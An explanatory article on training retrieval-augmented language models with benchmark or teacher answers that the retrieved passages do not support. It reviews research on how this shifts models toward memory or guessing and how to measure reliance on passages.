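# Training retrieval-augmented models on teacher answers or benchmark answers when the retrieved passages lack the answer

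## What are retrieval-augmented models trained on, and when do the passages fail to support the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives text from an outside collection along with the question it has to answer. On its own, the model has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and is patchy on obscure subjects. A search component, the retriever, picks a handful of short extracts from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals. The system puts these extracts, called the passages or the context, in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer.

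Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. One neural network turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and another did the same for the question. The retriever then took the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, five or ten of them during training. The answering model was BART-large, a text generator with 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues called those parameters the model's parametric memory, a term that now covers whatever a model can state from its trained weights without any passages. Newer systems use far larger models, and some retrievers match keywords instead of vectors, but they have the same parts.

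An answer can come from the passages, from parametric memory, or from both. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. They counted this as a strength. A system that can only copy words from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. The correct answers may not all have come from memory alone, though, since a passage can hold clues to an answer without containing it.

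Models not trained for this task use passages imperfectly. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models tested fell 20 to 30% short of a perfect score even when the prompt contained documents known to be relevant. Developers therefore fine-tune models, which means continuing their training on examples that each contain a question, some passages and a target answer. This causes problems when the passages do not support the target answer.

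### The training objective

Write $q$ for the question, $D$ for the passages and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target answer. Standard fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, D)$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the target. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the question, the passages and the part of the answer already written, and the loss is high where that probability is low. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, give the loss both with and without passages, and the two differ only in whether the probability is conditioned on $D$. Only the answer tokens count toward the loss.

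The formula does not compare $y$ with $D$. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) includes a question about the "Page Not Found" error code, which supposedly takes its name from room 404, where a famous laboratory kept the central database of error messages. The question is which laboratory, and the expected answer is CERN, the particle physics centre, though the story is a web legend. If the retriever finds a passage that places Room 404 at CERN, and the model gives "CERN" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, treating the answer as one token. If the passage only explains that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages, and the probability of "CERN" is 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. Training raises the probability of "CERN" in both cases, although the second passage does not mention a laboratory.

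In the second case "CERN" is an unsupported target, meaning a training answer that cannot be derived from the passages shown with it. Some training recipes produce such targets because of how they build examples. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns each passage retrieved for a question into a separate training example with the same target. If only one of three passages holds the answer, two of the examples have an unsupported target. Lin and colleagues intended this, reasoning that retrievers make mistakes and that a model trained this way can "lean into its parametric knowledge" when the passage is wrong.

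### Benchmark answers

The easiest training targets to obtain are the reference answers that come with public question-answering datasets. These benchmark answers are mostly short, such as "San Francisco Giants" for a question about who won the 2012 World Series. Misrahi and colleagues trained on a typical mixture of about 450,000 questions from ten datasets, the largest being HotpotQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. They attached five retrieved documents to each question and kept the dataset's answer as the target.

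The people who wrote benchmark answers had often read a text that supported them, but the retriever later fetches a different text. For MS MARCO, annotators wrote full-sentence answers from ten passages that came with each question. Lewis and colleagues kept the questions and answers but set the passages aside and had their retriever search Wikipedia instead. They pointed out that no encyclopedia contains the reference answer to one of the questions, about the weather in Volcano, California, and they expected lower scores as a result.

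*Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes passages that don't support the answer as a general problem with adding passages to an existing dataset. Whoever wrote the answer never saw the passages, so the answer may not match them and may even seem to contradict them.

How often the retriever misses the source passage depends heavily on the subject. *TriageRAG* (2026) is a favourable test because it generated its training questions from passages in the collection, so every question had a source passage to find, and many of the answers were copied word for word. A search for the question returned its source passage among the top five results for 87% of computer science questions, 78% of science questions and 48% of medical questions. Some of the misses are harmless, since another passage may contain the same fact. Still, a developer who trained on the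 whole medical pool with whatever the retriever returned would pair about half the answers with passages other than their source.

### Teacher answers

The other common source of targets is a second model, usually a stronger one. It is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. The method goes back to machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted small models that could do the work of large ones. Earlier distillation had trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Kim and Rush wanted it to match the teacher's distribution $q$ over whole sentences:

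$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEQ-KD}} = -\sum_{\mathbf{t}} q(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s}) \log p(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s})$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the source sentence, $\mathbf{t}$ runs over all possible translations and $p$ is the student's distribution. There are far too many possible translations to compute that sum, so they replaced the teacher's distribution with a single output, the best translation $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ that a search procedure could find, which leaves $-\log p(\hat{\mathbf{y}} \mid \mathbf{s})$. In practice this means training a teacher, having it translate the training set, and training the student on those translations as labels. The approximation is crude (for German and English the chosen sentence had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability), but their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

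The last step uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning with a different $y$, so the loss still doesn't measure whether the passages support $y$. This hardly matters in translation, because the source sentence contains nearly everything the target needs. But a question and its five retrieved passages may not contain the information needed for the answer.

When GPT-4 became available in 2023, developers no longer had to train their own teacher. The material given to the teacher varied considerably. In *SAIL*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2023) used 52,000 instructions with answers that GPT-4 had already written when given only the instruction. They then attached up to three web and Wikipedia search results to each instruction. A separate model compared each result with the GPT-4 answer to judge whether the result was informative or distracting. It rated most results neutral, meaning they neither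 supported nor contradicted the answer. The GPT-4 answer remained the training target even in these cases.

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the question, the passages and the verified answer. GPT-4 then wrote out the reasoning that led to the answer, with quotations from the passages. For a chosen fraction of the questions, they deliberately removed the supporting passage and left only irrelevant ones, without changing the training target, "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context." The target can therefore quote a document that is missing from the student model's input. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2024), a multilingual project, used GPT-4o and two open models to write training answers from relevant passages only.

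The mismatch can also arise by accident. Hwang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash explain the correct answers to reactor-licensing questions using three passages from one retriever, while the student model saw up to four passages from a different retriever. The authors noticed only afterwards that their targets might assert facts missing from the student's prompt. Students trained with passages scored 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points below students trained on the same explanations without passages. The authors put the mismatch first among three possible causes, but none of their experiments isolates it.

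Misrahi and colleagues closed this gap by having the teacher write its answers from exactly the passages the student would see. Their teacher, Mistral-7B, was no larger than one of the students, so it was "stronger" only in a loose sense.

A newer approach, on-policy distillation, trains the student on answers it writes itself instead of the teacher's. The teacher scores each token, and training makes a token more likely if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. The teacher can also have information the student lacks, such as the benchmark answer or the documents that support it, but more information does not reliably help. In *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured F1, the word overlap with the benchmark answer, on HotpotQA. The student scored 67.3 when its teacher had both the answer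 and the supporting documents, and 69.3 when its teacher had only the answer.

### When are the passages sufficient?

Rashtchian and Juan, with colleagues at Google and elsewhere, call a context sufficient if it has enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. They call it insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A very relevant passage can still be insufficient, as the passage about mistyped addresses and deleted pages is for a question about the 404 code.

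The definition depends only on the question and the passages, so one can apply it without knowing the benchmark answer. The team built an automatic rater, a language model that reads the question and the passages, works through what one would need to know, and judges whether the passages meet the definition. Human experts labelled 115 cases for comparison. The best version, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a written prompt and one worked example, agreed with them 93% of the time, which means about eight errors on a fairly small test set.

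The rater labeled the passages insufficient for many questions in standard benchmarks. The share was 55.4% for MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts together, and under a quarter for FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages by hand. These shares depend on the questions and the retriever, and they can vary widely within one dataset. In HotpotQA, the team found sufficient passages for over 88% of the training questions but only 44% of the development questions, so it drew its fine-tuning examples from the development set.

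A simpler test, which many researchers use, is to search the passages for the benchmark answer's wording. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, this test agreed with the experts 81% of the time, making more than twice as many errors as the rater. It can reject a passage that answers the question, such as one that places Room 404 at "the European Organization for Nuclear Research" without using the name "CERN". It can also accept a passage that doesn't answer the question, such as one about the invention of the Web at CERN that never mentions Room 404.

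In some cases, neither a word search nor the sufficiency rater alone can settle whether the passages support the target. FreshQA includes the question of how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The benchmark answer is nine, since sesame joined the list in 2023, but an older page would list eight. That page is sufficient, because a reader can get a definite answer from it, but it doesn't support the target "nine". Support depends on both the target and the passages. A developer preparing training data already has the target and can check it against the passages, for example with a model that judges whether one text follows from another, while a deployed system has no reference answer to check.

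### Where unsupported targets arise

The table shows the Room 404 question under each combination. The sufficient passage places Room 404 at CERN, while the insufficient one only explains what a 404 error is. The teacher's answers are invented for illustration.

| Source of the target | Sufficient passage | Insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answer | "CERN." Supported. (With a passage that placed the room in a different laboratory, it would be **unsupported**.) | "CERN." **Unsupported.** |
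| Teacher answer, written from the same passage | "According to the passage, the database was in Room 404 at CERN." Supported. | "The passage does not identify the laboratory." Supported. Or, from memory: "It was CERN." **Unsupported.** Or, as a guess: "It was Bell Labs." **Unsupported** and wrong. |
| Teacher answer, written without the passage | "It was CERN, near Geneva." Supported, except for Geneva: **partly unsupported**. | "It was CERN, near Geneva." **Unsupported.** |

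The benchmark answer is the same in both columns because it was fixed before the retriever ran. When the passages are insufficient, it cannot be right for the prompt, even if it is true. A teacher that sees the passages can abstain when they lack the answer, though strong models often answer wrongly instead. Misrahi and colleagues call their teacher's labels self-consistent because they come from the same passages that the student sees. Sharing the passages removes the accidental mismatch in the reactor study, but the teacher can still read the useless passage and write "CERN" from memory. A teacher's paragraph can also be only partly supported, mixing claims from the passages with claims from the teacher's own weights, whereas a one-word benchmark answer is either supported or not.

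The table doesn't show whether the student model already knows the answer. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) sorts training examples by whether the passages support the benchmark answer and whether the model answers correctly without them. When the passages don't support the target "CERN", a student that can already produce it unaided is trained on a fact in its weights, while a student that can't is trained on a new fact with no source in the prompt.

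## Why would an answer missing from the passages teach a model to ignore them?

Fine-tuning strengthens whatever helps a model predict the target. When the target is "CERN" and the passages never mention a laboratory, reading them more closely can't lower the loss. If the answer is already in the model's parametric memory, training can lower the loss by making the model rely more on that memory. Otherwise, training can only make the model memorise the answer or become more likely to name some laboratory whenever a question asks for one.

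### A toy model

A model with two adjustable weights shows the difference. It is only an illustration and leaves out nearly everything about a real network. Suppose the student gives the target the probability

$$p = \sigma(a\,s_c + b\,s_m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the support that the passages give the target, and $s_m$ is the support from memory. Each is 1 if the source points to the target, 0 if it points nowhere, and −1 if it points to a different answer. The weights $a$ and $b$ are the student's reliance on the passages and on memory, and both start at 1. The loss is −ln $p$, as before. One gradient step of unit size then changes the weights by

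$$\Delta a = (1-p)\,s_c, \qquad \Delta b = (1-p)\,s_m$$

A weight therefore grows when its source supported the target, and it grows more when the student had given the target a low probability. The last column of the table shows the probability, after one such step, that the student would give the passages' answer in a knowledge conflict, where the passages support one answer and memory supports another. This probability is $\sigma(a-b)$, which starts at 0.50.

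| Passages for the Room 404 question | Student knows "CERN"? | $s_c$, $s_m$ | $p$ | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Sides with passages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the room at CERN | Yes | 1, 1 | 0.88 | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0.50 |
| Place the room at CERN | No | 1, 0 | 0.73 | +0.27 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Only explain what a 404 error is | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0 | +0.27 | 0.43 |
| Place the room at another laboratory | Yes | −1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.27 |
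| Place the room at another laboratory | No | −1, 0 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Only explain what a 404 error is | No | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the passages lack the answer, but the student model can produce it from memory. The training step leaves reliance on the passages, $a$, unchanged, but increases reliance on memory by more than twice as much as it does when the passages support the target. Misleading passages do more damage because the step also lowers $a$. One example is the outdated web page that lists eight food allergens, paired with the benchmark answer "nine".

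In the last row neither weight moves, although the loss is still 0.69. The student can lower the loss in two ways that $a$ and $b$ don't capture. It can memorise this question with its answer, which raises $s_m$ from 0 towards 1. It can also answer more readily in general, which we can represent with a constant $k$ inside the sigmoid, the same for every question and starting at zero. One step raises $k$ by 0.50 in the last row and by 0.12 in the first, so the general readiness to answer grows faster on questions where neither the passages nor the student's memory supplies the answer.

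The toy model understates the harm that examples in the first row can do. When the passages and memory agree, both weights in the toy model rise by the same amount, so the balance between them doesn't change. But training on these examples can make real models rely less on context.

### When the student already knows the answer

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked context reliance during instruction tuning, the stage of fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out many kinds of requests. Context reliance rose at first and then fell, although one would expect it to keep rising because many of those requests come with a text to work from. For Llama 2 7B, trained on a general-purpose dataset called TULU, it went from about 30% to 60% and then back down to around 35%. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks, including the reading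 comprehension test SQuAD, kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

The team measured context reliance with passages that contradict well-known facts. One passage describes Johannes Kepler as the legendary poet who composed the Iliad and the Odyssey, and the question asks who wrote them. A model that answers "Kepler" has followed the passage, and one that answers "Homer" has answered from memory. One set had 400 questions of this type, about invented world events. A second set used biographies of 500 real people with names and achievements swapped. The team made the swaps with code because the automatic substitution in older tests had missed some mentions, leaving passages that contradicted themselves. A third set asked the model to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

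The rise and fall appeared with three model families (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral, all with about 7 billion parameters) and with three instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). It appeared whether the team updated all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent it. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

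Goyal and colleagues then tested some simple explanations. One was that the model might have memorised facts during training that contradicted the test passages. The team removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or its capital, then tested the model on false passages about capitals. Context reliance still fell. Another was that the fall might come from examples that ask for plain recall and supply no text, which make up most of Alpaca. The team kept only the 30% or so of examples that came with an input text, and context reliance fell again. It even fell during training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

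The SQuAD result matters most for retrieval-augmented training, since it means that even targets that the passage supports can shift a model towards relying on memory. The effect depended on whether the model needed the passage. Suppose one text states that Emmy loved playing the violin and another that Einstein did, and the question is which instrument the person played. Nobody can answer for Emmy without the text, but a language model probably already knows the answer for Einstein. Goyal and colleagues call the first kind of example context-critical and the second non-context-critical. They distinguished the two by measuring how well the model predicted the target without the context. When they discarded the quarter of Alpaca's examples that were easiest to predict without context, context reliance barely fell during training. With the same filter on SQuAD, it did not fall at all.

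The early part of a target can also make the context unnecessary for predicting the rest. If the request is to list a given country's five top goalscorers, the first name in the target reveals the country, and the model can complete the list without referring back to the context. Training always shows the model the earlier part of the target, so the later tokens teach it little about reading the context. A teacher's paragraph may contain many such tokens, while a one-word benchmark answer contains hardly any.

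### Why the fall comes after a rise

To explain the order of events, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. A transformer's attention mechanism assigns weights to the tokens in the prompt, and the weights sum to one, so extra attention to one token comes at the expense of the others. The toy model above has no such constraint. In their analysis the prompt consists of a context token (Bangkok), a subject token (Thailand) and a relation token (capital). At the start the relation token gets no attention. Write $\alpha$ for the attention on the context and $1-\alpha$ for the attention on the subject. The model scores the possible answers by

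$$z = \alpha\,v_c + (1-\alpha)\,v_s$$

where $v_c$ and $v_s$ list the support that each token lends to each answer. $v_s$ is the model's memory about Thailand. For a single training example, the push on attention towards the context is proportional to

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(v_c - v_s)\cdot(e_y - p)$$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability for each answer, and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The sign depends on which of the two tokens supports the correct answer more.

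In a context-critical example, the subject token favours no particular answer, so training shifts attention towards the context. In a non-context-critical example, both tokens point to the right answer, but the analysis assumes that memory supports it more strongly than the context does, so training shifts attention towards the subject. At first the context-critical examples have the larger effect, because the model's error on them is larger, and attention to the context rises. This reduces the error on those examples but increases it on the others, because the token that best supports their answers now gets less attention. At the next step the others have the larger effect, and attention shifts back to the subject.

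The proof covers two gradient steps at a suitable learning rate. It requires at least as many context-critical examples as non-critical ones, and it keeps the weights that store facts fixed. In Llama 2, attention to the context also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. The team did not claim that this caused the change in behaviour, because information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network.

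Two further results are relevant to missing answers. Adding an example with no context, which the model must answer from memory, strengthens the push towards the subject. Once training can change the weights that store facts, the model also starts to memorise the answers to its context-critical examples, so those examples gradually become non-critical.

The analysis assumes that any context contains the answer, but the formula also applies when it doesn't. If the passage is useless, $v_c$ doesn't support the correct answer, and if the passage is misleading, $v_c$ supports a wrong answer. If the student knows the correct answer, $v_s$ supports it in both cases, so training pushes the student towards memory more strongly than it would with a redundant passage. This follows from the formula, but Goyal and colleagues did not test it.

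Their remedies had limited success. Filtering out the non-critical examples worked, but it lowered scores on the standard benchmarks, and many instruction datasets don't separate the context from the question. Adding counterfactual examples to Alpaca helped on the swapped biographies but not on the quotations, and it cut SQuAD accuracy from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that direct attention, so that the model would store fewer new facts, helped on the invented world events but not on the other two sets, and it could limit performance on the standard benchmarks.

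### How well has this held up?

Comparisons of newer models mostly find an effect in the same direction. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, phrased in 19 ways. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept these statements less often than their base models did.

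The size of the effect depends heavily on the form of the false claim. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the base models followed it 65 to 87% of the time and the tuned models only 22 to 37%. When the same claim appeared in a short passage about Messi's supposed NBA career, the base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models 88 to 99%. Pandere and colleagues consider it sound to reject the single sentence, since nothing supports the claim.

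Retrieved passages usually resemble the longer version, so the loss in a working RAG system may be small. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed a single conflicting context at least 94% of the time, which also suggests a small loss. This result and the two comparisons don't contradict Goyal and colleagues, who followed models during training and saw the fall with full passages too. Released models have usually had several kinds of training after the base stage, and comparing the two end points can't show a rise and fall in between.

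Some shift towards memory can also be useful. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models answered questions correctly without any passage. With a passage added, they abandoned the correct answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Training on useless passages with correct targets, as Lin and colleagues did in *RA-DIT*, is meant to reduce this distraction. It is difficult to teach a student to ignore useless passages without also teaching it to ignore useful ones.

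Training on a narrow subject can make a model rely too much on its own knowledge. *ChipLingo* (2026), a project that trained models for electronic chip design, describes models that relied on what they had newly learned and ignored the retrieved documents. They could be less accurate with the correct document in the prompt than with no document at all. This fits the idea that a model relies less on context as it learns more of the answers itself.

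This rise and fall does not always occur in training, however. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small transformer that could label items either from examples in its prompt or from associations stored in its weights. The network first relied on the examples, then shifted to the stored associations and used the prompt only for the list of available labels. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found the same order on a task with handwritten characters but the reverse on a curve-fitting task, where the model began using the prompt late in training. The direction of the shift depends on the task and the data, as Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiments also suggest.

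### A different explanation: the chat template

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, attributed a related loss to general instruction tuning. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. The hidden sentence was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, each in its base version and its official instruction-tuned version. Most of the tuned versions missed the sentence more often than their base versions did.

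The cause was largely the chat template, the markers that show a conversational model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers, the tuned models made fewer errors, and some did better than their base versions. Llama 2 13B Chat could still find the sentence, and its recall of the key words rose from 92.1% with the markers to 95.8% without them.

The models paid less attention to the text in the user's turn when the markers were in place. Artificially increasing that attention in Llama 2 13B Chat raised recall to 93.8%, closing a little under half of the gap, but slightly lowered the score on DROP, a test that requires calculation as well as reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not be the whole explanation.

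The two accounts predict different failures. In Goyal and colleagues' account, a model's memory competes with the passage, so the model should have trouble mainly with passages on subjects covered in its training. The needle test involves no such competition, because the model has no memorized answer to the question. If tuning teaches a model to discount text in the user's turn, where RAG systems often put their passages, the model could also overlook passages on subjects that are new to it.

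Wang and colleagues largely agree with Goyal and colleagues that the problem comes from training examples a model can answer without the supplied text. They scored each example by the model's attention from the response to the user's text. At the threshold they chose, only 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as depending on the context. They then added a special token to those requests during training, and to every request at test time. Recall on the needle test rose from 34% to 70% for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT. The gains on SQuAD were steadier but smaller, between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset. These gains support the diagnosis indirectly, since the token may also encode other features of the marked examples. Goyal and colleagues' filter tests it more directly, because removing the suspect examples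 also eliminated the fall.

### When the student does not know the answer

So far, the student could have given the answers unaided. When the answer is in neither the passages nor the student's memory, the student in the toy model can lower the loss in only two ways, by memorising the question and answer or by answering more readily. Researchers have studied both, but in experiments without passages.

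Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at the second. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can learn what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the question is the single distribution that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

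$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, an intelligent "blind guess" on unfamiliar questions gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among their targets. If half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the target B and half have C, a model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D would raise the loss to ln 4, or 1.39.

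Kang and colleagues ran this experiment with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one model on targets spread evenly over the four letters. For the other, they spread the targets evenly only on familiar questions and used B or C on unfamiliar ones. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

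They repeated the test with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their target instead, the model said it didn't know more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. The "I don't know" targets have to match what the model doesn't know, and their number alone isn't enough.

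Applied to retrieval, this suggests that the training examples a student cannot answer teach it how to respond to other questions it cannot answer. If the targets in those examples are always names and dates, the student will respond with names and dates. Benchmark answers almost always take this form, as do answers the teacher wrote from memory. It is plausible that the result extends from closed-book questions to questions with useless passages, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

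Memorising new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a single model. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than it fitted examples it already knew, and as it eventually learned them, it began to make mistakes on facts it had known before. Stopping the training early limited the damage, and so did replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know".

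Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the result on newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained the model on 8,000 facts it already answered correctly and reliably and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had answered correctly before training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the facts it had never got right, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only on the facts it already answered correctly caused no such fall.

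Training on unknown facts seems to harm a model because the new facts overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues made up places, assigned them to countries, and trained a model on them. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after training on the realistic names, and by between 0 and 4 points after training on the codes. The damage shrank as the team mixed more code fragments into the names to make them less city-like. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece as well. A common view was that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, but in that case the codes should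 have done about as much harm as the realistic names.

This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because they studied what a model does with questions it could never answer, and learned guessing explains that behavior well. It is a poor explanation for the errors Kaplan and colleagues counted, which were on questions the model used to get right.

A model may also produce newly learned facts where they don't belong. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, though they note that earlier studies relied mainly on closed-book questions. This interference could be weaker when the prompt includes passages, because a student model that can read the answer there has less need to memorize it. That reason doesn't apply when the passages lack the answer.

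### Recalling and guessing

A student that ignores its passages may be recalling the answer or guessing, and a single answer can look the same either way. If the passages explain only what a 404 error is and the student replies "CERN", it may be recalling a story that links the error to CERN, or it may be guessing the best-known laboratory.

Learning to recall and learning to guess cause different problems. Recalled answers are often right, so recall does harm when the passages are better than the model's memory. A student trained to recall might go on listing eight food allergens even when the current page is among its passages. Guessing does harm when the passages are insufficient and the model should abstain. A student trained to guess may still use the passages well when they contain the answer, just as Kang and colleagues' models kept answering familiar questions correctly. In the toy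 model, too, training on an unknown answer paired with useless passages leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged and raises only the general readiness to answer. A developer would need to test with knowledge conflicts to catch the failure to follow good passages, and with useless passages to catch the guessing.

Whether an example teaches guessing or recall can change during training. On the first pass, an answer that the student doesn't know and the passages don't support can teach only guessing. After several passes the student may have memorised the answer, and the same example then rewards recall. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models began to learn unknown facts only after the first pass or two, so the number of passes affects whether a student learns to guess or to recall.

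A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to produce it reliably. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken a model's use of cues about the specific subject. The model then gives generic, plausible answers even to questions whose answers it has stored. Training the student on such facts can therefore teach it to guess rather than recall.

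When the passages lack the answer, a target trains recall if the student already knows the answer and guessing if it doesn't. A large model may remember "CERN", while a small one may have to guess it. A teacher that knows much more than its student is likely to write some answers from memory that the student has never learned, and when the passages are insufficient, those answers teach the student to guess. Benchmark answers about obscure subjects have the same effect, while those about famous subjects mostly train recall.

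## How can one tell whether a model answered from the passages or from memory?

Suppose a student model is given a passage that places Room 404 at CERN, and it answers "CERN". It may have taken the answer from the passage or from memory. Both count as correct, so a student that learns to ignore its passages can keep its accuracy if it remembers the answers.

Accuracy can also reward a model for answering from memory. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) told models to extract the answer from the retrieved documents and to reply "NO-RES" if it wasn't there. The base version of Llama 2 7B beat the instruction-tuned version by about 18 percentage points on TriviaQA. But the base model often gave the correct answer when no document contained it, which raised its score and broke the instruction. This explains only part of the lead, since base models stayed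 ahead after the team dropped the instruction.

A quick check is to search the passages for each correct answer. *Self-RAG* (2023), which trains a model to judge the passages it retrieves, reports that 2% of that model's correct answers were missing from its passages, compared with 15 to 20% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The search finds answers that the model can't have copied, but an answer found in the passages may still have come from memory. To separate the two sources, an experimenter has to make them conflict or remove one.

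### Making the passage contradict memory

Entity substitution makes the passage contradict the model's memory, as in Goyal and colleagues' Kepler passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, and the question is whom the US fought in the First World War.

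The team kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$), and computed a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For a T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The choice of test questions can therefore determine the result. Training on lower-ranked passages, fewer of which contained the answer, also raised the ratio, as one would expect if training on answers missing from the passages teaches a model to answer from memory.

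The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 40% and something else 40%, the ratio is only 33%, even though the model followed the passage in fewer than half the cases. One edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, nearly half were inventions of this kind. A student model that has learned to guess could therefore get a low ratio, so all three shares need reporting.

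Edited passages can also read oddly. Human graders found 84% of them fluent, against 98% of the originals. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* uses this difference in fluency to explain why two studies disagree. In Longpre and colleagues' study, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. The two teams also used different models, so fluency may not fully explain the disagreement.

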